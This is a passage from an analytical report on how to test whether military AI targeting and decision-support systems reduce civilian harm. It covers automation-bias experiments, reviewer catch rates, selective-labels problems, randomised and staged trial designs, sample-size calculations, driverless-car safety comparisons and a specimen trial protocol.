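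The same plan could test a decision-support system if the testers counted the civilians it recommended as targets, then ran the exercises with the officers who would review its recommendations. In either case, a pass should cover only the conditions tested. If the army wants to use the drone in snow, or the enemy starts moving launchers in bread vans, the approval should lapse until the drone has flown another 630 sorties in those conditions.

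## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

With a decision-support system, the number of civilians attacked depends on the human reviewers as well as the software. Suppose the software wrongly flags 100 civilians. Reviewers who study each case for themselves might catch 80 of these mistakes, and the army would attack the other 20 civilians. Reviewers who tend to assume the software is right might catch only 30, and the army would attack 70.

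A better program doesn't necessarily make up for worse reviewing. If a new version wrongly flagged only 50 civilians, the deferential reviewers would catch 15 and let 35 through, still more than the independent reviewers let through with the old version.

Automation bias is relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. Aversion can kill civilians when the advice is a warning. Suppose civilians have wandered into the target area before 20 of 100 planned strikes. The software detects 18 of these cases and gives 4 false alarms. A crew that obeyed every warning would harm civilians in 2 strikes and call off 4 strikes needlessly. A crew that dismissed half of the correct warnings, and spotted nothing the software had missed, would harm civilians in 11 strikes.

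Both over-reliance on automation and aversion to it have contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missiles killed three people. The system's automated tracking and identification had failed, and the usual practice was to rely on its automatic settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the Vincennes as an example of aversion. By the paper's account, the warship's combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

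### Taking advice from a random robot

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested 135 students in a laboratory and 423 American adults online. In each of 12 trials, the participant saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol on each photograph marking the people there as enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. In half of the trials, the robot disagreed with the participant's first answer, whether or not that answer was right.

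| | Students | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their decision about firing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, participants almost always kept their answers, so their average accuracy over all 12 trials fell by about half as much as the table shows, roughly 9 points in the laboratory and 12 online.

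People will reverse a simulated decision to kill on worthless advice, but this task made deferring unusually reasonable. Participants had to rely on a fading memory, whereas an analyst who doubts a recommendation can usually look at the footage again. The participants' average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100. Nobody told them how often the robot was wrong, and the online group rated it as more capable than themselves. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not design the task to model military target identification. They also found that participants who had first identified civilians were less likely to change their minds than those who had first identified enemies, so bad advice to attack was less persuasive than bad advice to hold fire.

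### Nine countries and a military academy

Horowitz and Kahn gave a different task to 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

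Respondents changed 23% of their answers. Random advice contradicts a person's first answer about half of the time, so they probably changed their answers in nearly half of the cases where the advice disagreed with them. Knowing a little about AI seemed to make people more deferential. After AI advice, the predicted chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. A changed answer is not necessarily a mistake, so these rates measure the overall influence of the advice, not just automation bias.

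In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with the 702 civilians in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis covers only the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the advice against the picture. Cadets changed their answer to match wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, and civilians did so in 9.0%. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the predicted rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

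The researchers think military education may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets also differed from the civilians in other ways. They all attended one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries and took the test three years earlier. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% right during practice compared with the civilians' 52%, but adjusting for this did not remove the difference.

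The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the rounds with AI advice, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure seems too high, because the advice was correct in only about half of those rounds, so people would have had to reject about nine-tenths of the correct advice. The count probably includes many people whose first answer already matched the advice, so they had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's own answer.

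### Soldiers who trusted people more

*Black Box Warfare* (2026, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*), the largest military study, provides evidence against automation bias. It describes two experiments with a replica of a real targeting tool. The sample was 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

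It is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically approve whatever a computer recommends, but weaker evidence that they catch its mistakes, because approval rates measure trust. If officers approve 70% of the software's recommendations and 80% of a human analyst's, they trust the software less but could still be approving most of its false positives. Extra detail that raises approvals helps only if it leads people to approve more of the right targets.

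*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, directly measured whether people made the right decision. In 2024, the researchers had 81 Australian trainee officers act as gunners protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 video clips of a stranger approaching with either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera, and decided whether to shoot. The clips had either no labels or correct or incorrect ones like those recognition software produces. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether the trainees decided correctly.

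The researchers suspected that the first 54 participants had seen the objects too clearly, so they darkened and blurred the footage for the other 27. Correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect. The second round produced only about 108 decisions for each type of label, so chance alone could create a difference of about 12 percentage points between two types. A modest benefit or harm from the labels could easily have gone unnoticed.

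Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, offer two explanations for the result. The briefing had warned participants that labels could be wrong, and people tend to trust their own eyes. If so, the results from Australia and from Holbrook's laboratory are compatible, because the participants in Australia could see the object in the stranger's hand, while Holbrook's had nothing left to look at. An officer reviewing a name that software has picked from phone records is probably closer to Holbrook's participants, because the officer cannot see on a screen whether the person belongs to an armed group.

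### Can volunteers stand in for targeting staff?

Studies of students and survey respondents can show that a mental habit exists, but not reliably how often it affects trained staff, as the difference between the cadets and the civilians suggests. Even the military samples are imperfect substitutes for such staff, because only 4 of the 81 Australians had combat experience and the cadets were not yet officers.

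Low stakes could bias the results in either direction. The online participants in the robot experiment earned $4.50, and the cadets earned a tiny amount of course credit. Real targeting staff know that people will die, which may make them check more carefully. But they also know that a fighter they spare may kill their own soldiers, and their commander may want more targets. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine partly to share the blame with it. Participants have little reason to do this in an experiment where nobody can be blamed.

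The experiments also probably make people look more independent than they would be at work. Horowitz and Kahn, like Holbrook and colleagues, asked participants for their own answer before giving them the advice. Someone reviewing a target list sees the software's answer first and may never form a separate opinion. The experiments therefore cannot establish how often reviewers in any real headquarters would catch the software's mistakes.

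### Less time and more names

People in these studies relied on advice more when they were less sure of themselves. In the robot experiment, students who kept their answers had started with an average confidence of 66, compared with 49 for those who deferred to the robot. In the nine-country survey, people who got every practice aircraft right changed 18% of their answers after AI advice, while those who got none right changed more than 25%. Anything that makes reviewers less certain, such as poor video or a short deadline, may therefore make them defer more to the machine.

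The direct evidence on time pressure is thin. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds had a shorter time limit (7 seconds instead of 10) and a more obscured picture, and they always came last, so any of these differences could have caused the increase. Neither time limit is a realistic test of target review. Early reports did claim that Israeli officers had only seconds to check each of Lavender's suggestions, but Kahn and colleagues think that claim is probably incorrect.

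Workload matters even if each reviewer is conscientious. Ten reviewers who split a list of 100 names over an eight-hour shift have 48 minutes for each name, but less than 5 minutes if the list has 1,000. Suppose that 5% of the names on each list are civilians listed by mistake, and that the reviewers catch 80% of these mistakes at the slower pace and 30% at the faster one. They would approve 1 civilian from the short list and 35 from the long one, so a list ten times as long would lead to 35 times as many mistaken approvals.

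Accurate software can make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has approved 200 correct recommendations in a row may not look closely at the next one.

Displayed confidence has a similar effect. In the nine-country survey, people followed AI advice slightly more often when they read that the algorithm had undergone "extensive testing and training" than when it was still being tested. The cadets also responded to this description. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as good judgement, which it would be if better-tested software gave better advice, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Overconfident software, such as the Air Force's experimental target-recognition system, would badly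 mislead an officer with the same habit.

### Checking a record against itself

An alert, sceptical and unhurried reviewer can still miss a mistake because the evidence is wrong. Suppose that 60 of the software's 100 false positives come from outdated records and 40 from other errors. The reviewers use the same records, so they catch none of the 60. They catch 80% of the other 40, or 32, and approve 68 civilians as targets, almost as many as the 70 that the deferential reviewers approve.

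Adding reviewers with the same records would help little. If a second team caught 80% of the remaining 8 ordinary errors, about 62 civilians would still be on the list. If the second team instead used recent satellite images to spot half of the outdated records, the number would fall to 38. Reviewers need new evidence to catch mistakes like the old entry for the school in Minab.

Reviewers may also influence each other. The Modern War Institute describes an experiment in which some flight crews had automated cues and others used only a paper checklist. When the cues were wrong, the crews who had them followed them more often and talked less before deciding. Two people reviewing the same recommendation may therefore provide much less than two independent checks.

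Reviewers may also miss mistakes because of what the software leaves out. A commander may see several plausible targets and overvalue the recommended one, or the software may have narrowed the choices before the commander sees them (War on the Rocks, 2026). If a program ranks ten possible targets and displays three, the reviewer cannot choose the isolated depot in seventh place. The software may also fail to display a warning. Kahn and colleagues did not test whether people fail to act when no warning appears, although this may be the more important danger for tools meant to alert crews to civilians.

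### Evidence that support tools can help

Some people use algorithmic advice well. In the nine-country survey, among respondents with low practice scores, those who knew little about AI corrected a mistake in about half of the relevant changes they made after algorithmic advice, compared with nearly 70% for those who knew the most. The National Intelligence University (2023) found that experienced professionals performed cognitive tasks more accurately when an AI agent gave more explainable recommendations, but participants who considered themselves experts engaged reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. Neither study involved choosing targets for real strikes, but both suggest that training and explanation are worth testing.

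Explanations need testing because they can also make bad advice more convincing. An explanation that a man "changed phones four times and met two suspects" may persuade a reviewer that he is a fighter without making it any more likely that he is one. Showing the date of each record and any evidence against the recommendation would be more useful, because the reviewer could check them.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive advice, or providing advice only on request. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which similar measures reduced overreliance. Deciding first is sensible but not enough on its own. Their participants had all committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed.

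### What a trial should record

How often reviewers agree with the software is a very poor measure of how well they review, though armies could easily report it. Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 people the software flagged, 900 of them fighters and 100 civilians.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the software | 90% | 90% |
| Overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Overrides that were right | 80 | 10 |
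| Fighters wrongly removed | 20 | 90 |
| Civilians approved for attack | 20 | 90 |

Reviewer B did no better than someone crossing out names at random. An army that recorded only agreement and the number of overrides could not tell the two apart.

A trial therefore needs cases in which the organisers know the right answer, with mistakes planted among them. It should record:

- the reviewer's own judgement before seeing the software's, at least for a random sample of cases;
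- whether the reviewer accepted or overrode each recommendation, and whether that was right;
- the same for warnings, including cases where the software should have given one and did not;
- the time spent on each decision, and which sources the reviewer opened.

The time reviewers take is a useful but ambiguous sign of how carefully they check. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* describes experiments in which people judging X-rays for fractures took longer over advice from an algorithm than over advice from a human, even when the human was supposedly an expert radiologist. Extra time may reflect careful checking or mere reluctance. Very short times are easier to interpret, since nobody can examine an hour of footage in 20 seconds.

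The organisers should also test the software without reviewers and the reviewers without software, because the two together can do worse than either alone. They need to plant many mistakes. A few dozen are enough to distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 30%, but an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 80% and 70% requires about 290 in each group. The trial should last for full shifts at a realistic pace, since reviewers who catch nearly everything in the first hour may catch much less in the tenth.

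### When no reviewer remains

With an autonomous weapon system, all 100 mistaken flags in the first example would lead to attacks unless the weapon's own safeguards stopped them. Removing the independent reviewers would increase the number of civilians attacked from 20 to 100, and removing the deferential ones would increase it from 70 to 100. The software's false positives would have to fall by 80% in the first case and 30% in the second to keep that number from rising. An army therefore needs to know how many mistakes its reviewers catch before it can say how accurate an autonomous weapon must be.

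Removing human reviewers could reduce civilian harm where they dismiss correct warnings. In the earlier example, a weapon that held fire whenever it issued a warning would harm civilians in 2 strikes instead of 11. It would also call off a few attacks needlessly, which a commander might accept.

Automation bias could also affect the people who approve the weapon's target profile. They might trust a high test score without asking which vehicles the test included. If they approved a profile that misidentified water tankers as rocket launchers, every weapon using it could repeat the mistake, with no later reviewer to catch it.

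## What study could compare strikes with and without the system?

Range trials and reviewer experiments use prearranged scenes. To learn whether a system spares civilians in a real war, researchers have to compare what happened with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same targets without the system. Suppose an army uses new software to find a depot, bombs it at night and kills two civilians. Without the software, officers might have bombed the depot at noon and killed nine, or never found it and killed nobody. No one can observe both outcomes, so a study has to use other strikes to estimate what would have happened without the software.

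Most of the possible study designs suit decision-support systems, because people still approve each strike. These designs give only indirect evidence about an autonomous weapon system unless the study lets the system attack without human approval.

### The targets that people spared

Suppose staff nominate 1,000 targets. Officers strike 400 of them, and 32 of those strikes harm civilians. Analysts then run a new system on the files for the same 1,000 targets. It also picks 400 targets, but not the same 400.

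| | Targets | Strikes that harm civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Officers struck, and the system would too | 300 | 15 |
| Officers struck, but the system would not | 100 | 17 |
| Officers spared, but the system would strike | 100 | Unknown |
| Officers spared, and the system would too | 500 | None |

The system would have avoided 17 of the officers' harmful strikes, but it would also have attacked 100 targets that the officers spared, and nobody knows who was there. It could have carried out anywhere from 15 to 115 harmful strikes in total. It would have done better than the officers only if fewer than 17 of the 100 extra strikes had harmed civilians.

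This is the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are visible only for targets that somebody struck. Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and three colleagues named it in 2017 while studying bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting the same problem at a company that made small loans. The company could use repayment records to check the software when it would have refused a loan that the loan officers made, but had no such records for loans that the officers refused and the software would have made.

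The officers may have spared the extra 100 targets because of something that never reached the file, such as a phone call from an informant. The rate of harm among those targets could therefore differ from the 5% among the 300 that both would strike. The system's total would be 20 only if the rates were the same. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such private information leads to misleading evaluations. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets only a range of possible answers when the decision-maker saw more than the algorithm did.

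Analysts can at least work out how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the result. If strikes on the extra targets were three times as likely to harm civilians as strikes on the shared ones, 15 of the 100 extra strikes would do so. The total would then be 30 harmful strikes with the system and 32 without it. If they were four times as likely, the total with the system would rise to 35. Officers who know why they spared the extra targets could then judge which ratio is more plausible.

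### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the system runs alongside the officers, and analysts record its choices without acting on them. A shadow-mode study produces a table like the one above without adding any attacks. It is good evidence about the system as a brake, because the 17 harmful strikes the system would have stopped really happened. The records would also include the 83 harmless strikes it would have stopped.

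The study provides much less evidence about the system as a source of new targets. But an army can gather some by keeping a drone over buildings that officers have spared, whereas a court cannot find out how a jailed defendant would have behaved. Suppose analysts pick 50 of the extra 100 targets at random, check the footage from the moment when the system would have attacked, and see civilians inside the likely blast area at 15 of them. That is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 45%, which suggests that the system would have done worse than the officers. The estimate is rough, because people indoors don't appear on film and some people in the blast area would escape unhurt.

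The analysts have to freeze the software and give it only the information the officers had at the time. If someone adds "school next door" to a file after a strike and the system reads that file, it will appear to have predicted the harm.

Shadow mode also doesn't measure how officers would react to the software. They might ignore its good advice or follow its bad advice, and a longer target list might lead them to order more strikes. Only a study in which officers use the system can measure these effects.

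### Giving the tool to some teams and not others

The closest model is a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes it as the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. At a first hearing, the judge chose between demanding cash bail and releasing the defendant on a signed promise. Software called the Public Safety Assessment scored the risk that the defendant would miss court or commit a crime, and a formula turned the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw this advice in a randomly chosen half of the cases.

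*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 76% when the judge had. The advice had some influence, but it did not significantly improve the decisions. These are interim results from one county, so they are weak evidence of how well targeting software would work. The method is more useful, because it compares people with and without the software even though nobody sees what would have happened under a different decision.

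Suppose an army does the same with targets, and each half of the trial, or arm, receives 1,000 nominations.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Targets struck | 400 | 380 |
| Strikes that harmed civilians | 32 | 20 |
| Strikes that harmed no civilians | 368 | 360 |

Researchers can count the drop of 12 harmful strikes directly, because a target that nobody attacks produces no harmful strike. Random assignment also lets them estimate a drawback of the tool. Each arm should have started with about the same number of targets that the army could strike without harming civilians, so the officers with the tool passed up about eight more of these than the officers without it. The total number passed up in each arm is unknown, but the comparison doesn't require it.

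Someone still has to decide how much a missed target matters compared with a harmful strike. If they count equally, the tool prevents a net four mistakes per 1,000 targets. If a missed target counts a tenth as much, the net gain is equivalent to preventing 11.2 harmful strikes per 1,000 targets. D'Amour recommends stating such weights openly because the two kinds of mistake often affect different people. In lending, for example, the lender loses money on a bad loan, but the applicant is the one harmed by a wrongful refusal.

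The Wisconsin trial had no arm in which software decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for the results of such an arm. The range was narrow enough to show that the risk scores alone would have led to more needless demands for bail than the judge made. The researchers also applied the method to Llama 3, a language model that had played no part in the trial, and found that it did worse than the judge. An army could also test later versions of its software on stored trial files. But a trial of decision support would give only a range for the results of an autonomous weapon system, and the range would be wide if the weapon often chose targets that people had spared.

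### Why a target is not a defendant

The bail method assumes that the advice affects the outcome only through the judge's choice between two options. Targeting software may also change the weapon, the time of day or the direction of attack. If officers with the tool strike the same house at night instead of at noon, the outcome changes even though the decision to strike does not. Counting harmful strikes in each arm still works, but the calculation of missed targets becomes unreliable because a target that is safe to strike at night may not be safe to strike at noon.

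Cases also have to be independent, meaning that giving the judge a score for one defendant doesn't affect the next decision. Targeting decisions do affect one another. Killing a commander may send his fighters into a village that another team is watching. If teams share aircraft, a team that finds targets faster may take the aircraft another team needed. An officer who uses the tool in the morning may also apply its reasoning when working without it in the afternoon, which would make the two arms more alike and lead the study to underestimate the tool's effect.

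Targeting software generates new targets, whereas courts decide only the cases that the police bring them. If a study assigns the tool target by target, both arms get the same number of targets, so the comparison leaves out any harm from extra strikes. A study of the campaign claim therefore has to assign the tool to whole teams and count all the harm each team causes.

A decision doesn't determine what happens next, either. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a defendant may or may not manage to pay the bail a judge sets. Similarly, an officer may approve a strike that never happens because of cloud or because the vehicle has moved. Analysts should keep such targets in the study, since the system might reduce civilian harm partly by delaying strikes until they become pointless.

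Finally, a court keeps records of missed hearings and new charges. No clerk records every civilian whom an air strike kills.

### Introducing the system in stages

An army rarely has enough equipment or instructors to give every unit a new system at once. If it chooses the order at random, the units still waiting provide a comparison. Suppose 8% of strikes harm civilians in every unit at first. Over the same months, the share falls to 5% in the units that get the system and to 6% in those still waiting. Only one of the three percentage points is then due to the system, because the waiting units improved by two points without it.

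Comparing units that have the system with units still waiting for it works only if civilian harm in the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. It might not have if headquarters gives the system first to its best units, or to those in the heaviest fighting. The comparison also fails if early units pass their target lists to units that are still waiting.

The number of units matters as much as the number of strikes. With six units, there are only 20 ways to choose which three get the system first, so even the most favourable result would arise by luck one time in 20. With twelve units, there are 924 ways to choose the first six, so the most favourable result would arise by luck one time in 924.

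### Comparing strict and lenient officers

Many courts assign cases to judges almost at random, and some judges release more people than others. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes how Lakkaraju's team used these differences to compare algorithms with judges. An army could use the same method by assigning target files to its reviewers at random.

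Suppose a strict officer and a lenient one each review 1,000 similar files. The strict officer approves 400 strikes, of which 32 harm civilians. The lenient officer approves 500, of which 60 do. Analysts then exclude the 100 of the lenient officer's strikes that the software rates most dangerous. All 500 strikes took place, so the analysts know their outcomes. If 35 of the excluded strikes harmed civilians, then 25 of the remaining 400 did, compared with 32 of the strict officer's 400.

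This design tests the software as a second check on a lenient officer, not as a replacement for officers. It is one of the most attractive designs because it needs no new attacks and no live use of the system. It fails if the army sends the hardest files to its most experienced staff, because a difference in harm could then come from the files. It also does not measure whether officers behave differently once they have the software.

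No officer, however lenient, will approve an attack on a working hospital. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections fail for such cases because they assume every case has some chance of a visible outcome. It proposes learning from the experts' agreement instead. Suppose five officers independently review the extra 100 targets in the first example, and all refuse the same 20. If analysts count strikes on those 20 as harmful, the system's minimum number of harmful strikes rises from 15 to 35, and the system does worse than the officers even if none of the other 80 strikes is harmful. But the officers might have refused because the targets were worthless, or because they had all read the same outdated record.

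### Before and after

Much of the existing evidence comes from before-and-after comparisons, because they need little more than a casualty count and a start date. This is also the weakest design, because it attributes every change around that date to the system. In Somalia, for example, looser rules arrived shortly before Maven did, so a before-and-after comparison would mix the effects of the two. The start date can also be uncertain. *Double Standards* dates the near-certainty rule in Pakistan to almost two years before its announcement.

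An army could make such a study more convincing by announcing in advance the date it will introduce the system, and by keeping its rules and casualty cut-offs fixed for a year before and after. Tracking a similar command that does not get the system would help more, because a ceasefire or a change in press coverage might affect both commands.

### Is it right to randomise?

People living near a target cannot refuse to take part in a trial, as medical patients can. This is a serious objection, but it applies equally to introducing the system without a trial. The same people would be exposed to the system, and no one would learn whether it reduced civilian harm.

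Assigning the tool by lottery is defensible if the army does not know which way of working is safer and every strike in both arms fully complies with the law. The lottery should decide only which team gets the tool, never whether to attack someone. Some methods from research on selective labels rely on the decision-maker acting partly in order to learn. A bank, for example, can grant a few loans it would normally refuse and see who repays. But an army must not bomb a house after its officers have decided to spare it, just to find out who was inside.

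Software in shadow mode should show officers its warnings immediately, even if this spoils part of the study, while its recommendations to attack stay hidden. If the software detected a child walking towards a target and the researchers hid the alert to protect their comparison, they would be letting the officers kill a child they could have saved. A tool that only gives warnings is better suited to a staged introduction, in which the software stays off in units still waiting for it, so that nobody withholds a warning about a known danger.

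The law also limits how long a trial can last. Once it is clear that a tool protects civilians, the duty to take feasible precautions makes it hard to justify keeping the tool from half the teams.

### How many strikes would it take?

Harmful strikes are a minority in most campaigns, so a study needs many strikes to detect a change. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) while accepting a 5% risk of finding one that does not exist. If *p*₁ is the share of strikes that harm civilians without the system and *p*₂ is the share with it, the number of strikes needed in each arm is approximately

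n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Fall in the share of strikes that harm civilians | Strikes per arm | If harmful strikes cluster by team | If investigators miss half of the harmful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | 200 | 380 | 430 |
| 8% to 4% | 550 | 1,070 | 1,140 |
| 8% to 6% | 2,550 | 4,970 | 5,300 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,700 | 9,100 | 9,400 |

Halving the rate of civilian harm is fairly easy to detect when the rate is high. Detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% takes more than eight times as many strikes as detecting a drop from 8% to 4%. It also takes far more than the 300 trials without an error that would put an upper bound of 1% on a single system's error rate.

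Strikes by the same team are clustered because they share staff, sources and neighbourhood. To account for this, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of strikes per team and ρ measures how alike a team's results are. The table assumes 20 strikes per team and a ρ of 0.05, which gives a factor of 1.95.

The number of deaths varies more than the number of harmful strikes, so a study that counts deaths takes longer. Suppose a harmful strike kills four civilians on average, with a standard deviation of six. If the system halves the share of harmful strikes from 8% to 4%, a study that counts deaths needs about 1,900 strikes per arm, compared with 550 for one that counts harmful strikes. A single attack like the one on the port of Ras Isa, which killed at least 80 people, could decide the result.

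Many wars have too few strikes for a trial. American forces carried out 124 strikes in Somalia in 2025, and at that rate it would take almost nine years to reach the 1,100 needed for even the easiest version of a trial to detect a fall from 8% to 4%. The campaign against the Houthis that spring involved more than 1,000 strikes, which may still have been too few. The 13,000 American strikes on Iran would have been enough to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% if the strikes were independent and investigators found all the harm.

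A larger sample cannot correct for a detection rate that differs between the arms, which could make a useless tool appear to prevent harm.

### What driverless cars needed

Road safety researchers have made a similar comparison between machines and people, with far better data. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with human drivers over the same distance in its operating areas, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

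Those percentages depend on a matched human baseline. The company uses human crashes from the same counties, counts only passenger vehicles, and leaves out freeways. It weights the human rate by how much its cars drive in each part of a city, because dense districts have more crashes. It also adjusts for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that are missing from police records. The company calculated the results itself, but it publishes the crash and mileage data so that others can check them.

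*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, shows how much the definition of a crash can matter. Companies had to report even tiny scrapes by their driverless cars, whereas people seldom call the police about a scratched bumper. The researchers therefore read 736 crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They concluded that only 22% of the crashes were possibly serious enough.

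That left 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. Those cars had driven about 50 million miles, and people had driven 222 billion (Carrier Management, 2026). The rates were 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles, so the cars crashed 68% less often. Judging by the study's figures, about 18% of the cars' incidents passed the filter. Counting all of them would have given roughly 7 per million miles, which would probably have made the cars look much more dangerous than people.

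The average also hid large differences between cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the cars had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin they had slightly more, though the sample was small. Part of the San Francisco result may be due to the human figures covering the wider urban area, including Oakland, while the cars drove mainly in the city itself.

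Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that judging the crash reports was subjective and that the company supplied the mileage figures. In 31 of the 64 crashes the car was empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that the cars outperform a careful driver. But studies using different methods have reached similar conclusions, which makes the overall finding more credible.

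An army would need to adapt each step, measuring harm per engagement instead of per mile. The study would have to match engagements by type of target, district, weapon and time available, and apply the same standard of evidence to both groups. Comparing officially confirmed deaths under the new system with Airwars' count for the old one would bias the result in the new system's favour, because official counts tend to be lower.

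Some armies do not publish how many strikes they carry out. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) deals with a similar gap for driverless cars by comparing the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data but cannot measure crash rates. The same approach could show that mistaken identity caused half of all harmful strikes before a system arrived and a quarter afterwards. But the share could fall that much even if the system prevented nothing, for example if cases of mistaken identity stayed at 10 while harmful strikes rose from 20 to 40.

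Even with excellent data, two difficulties remain. The first is that the most serious outcomes may be too rare to compare. Waymo says that its cars have not driven far enough for a separate test of fatal crashes. At the rate in the insurance institute's study, human drivers would have had only about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. The second is that an increase in volume can outweigh a lower rate of harm. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, Waymo's cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before the total number of injury crashes rose. Traffic is unlikely to grow that much, but target lists have grown by far more.

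### A specimen protocol

The following protocol is for a decision-support tool that has already passed tests like those in the earlier test plan. It assumes a long campaign with about 2,600 strikes a year.

| Part of the study | Rule fixed before it starts |
|---|---|
| Assignment | Twenty planning teams have the same sensors, rules and casualty cut-offs. Every two weeks, a lottery gives ten of them the tool |
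| Main outcome | Civilian casualty incidents per team per fortnight, counted in the fortnight when the team nominated the target |
| Other outcomes | Strikes, civilian deaths and injuries, damage to essential services, and objectives achieved from a list made beforehand |
| Desk review | Assessors examine every strike without knowing whether the team had the tool |
| Ground investigation | Investigators visit the sites of 600 randomly chosen strikes, 300 from each arm, whether or not anyone has reported harm |
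| Analysis | Statisticians independent of the army and the manufacturer follow a plan that they deposit with an outside body |
| Pass mark | Fewer incidents with the tool, with the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference below zero, and no fewer objectives achieved |

If each team carries out five strikes a fortnight, each arm will have about 1,300 strikes in a year. That is enough to detect a fall from 8% to 4% in the share of strikes that harm civilians, even if the desk review finds only 60% of harmful strikes and strikes by the same team in the same fortnight tend to have similar results. The main outcome is total civilian harm rather than harm per strike, so extra strikes count against the tool if they harm civilians. The army can reply that the extra strikes achieved more, but only by citing objectives on the original list.

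If each team alternates between working with and without the system every fortnight, analysts can compare the team with itself, but what staff learn from the system will carry over into the weeks without it. Longer periods would reduce this problem but require more teams.

The ground investigation checks whether the desk review detects harm equally well in both arms. Suppose investigators find 24 harmful strikes among the 300 without the tool, of which the desk review had found 15, and 12 among the 300 with the tool, of which it had found 7. The detection rates are 63% and 58%, so the desk totals are roughly comparable between arms. If the desk review had found only 4 of those 12, it would have exaggerated the tool's benefit. The sample has to be random, because visiting only the places where someone has complained would miss unreported harm.

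Six hundred visits is almost six times as many as Khan and Gopal made in Iraq, and some sites will be too dangerous to visit or under enemy control. For those sites, the investigators should use satellite images and telephone interviews instead, and report the results separately. The political declaration on explosive weapons offers some support for outside access. Morais Figueiredo and Lewis note that it commits states to help the United Nations, the Red Cross and civil society groups collect data on harm.

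A trial of an autonomous weapon system would use a lottery to assign each mission to the weapon or a drone crew, after an officer had approved the mission for either. The weapon could fly only in conditions covered in its range trials. This comparison would measure what happens when no person makes the final choice, which a trial of decision support cannot do.

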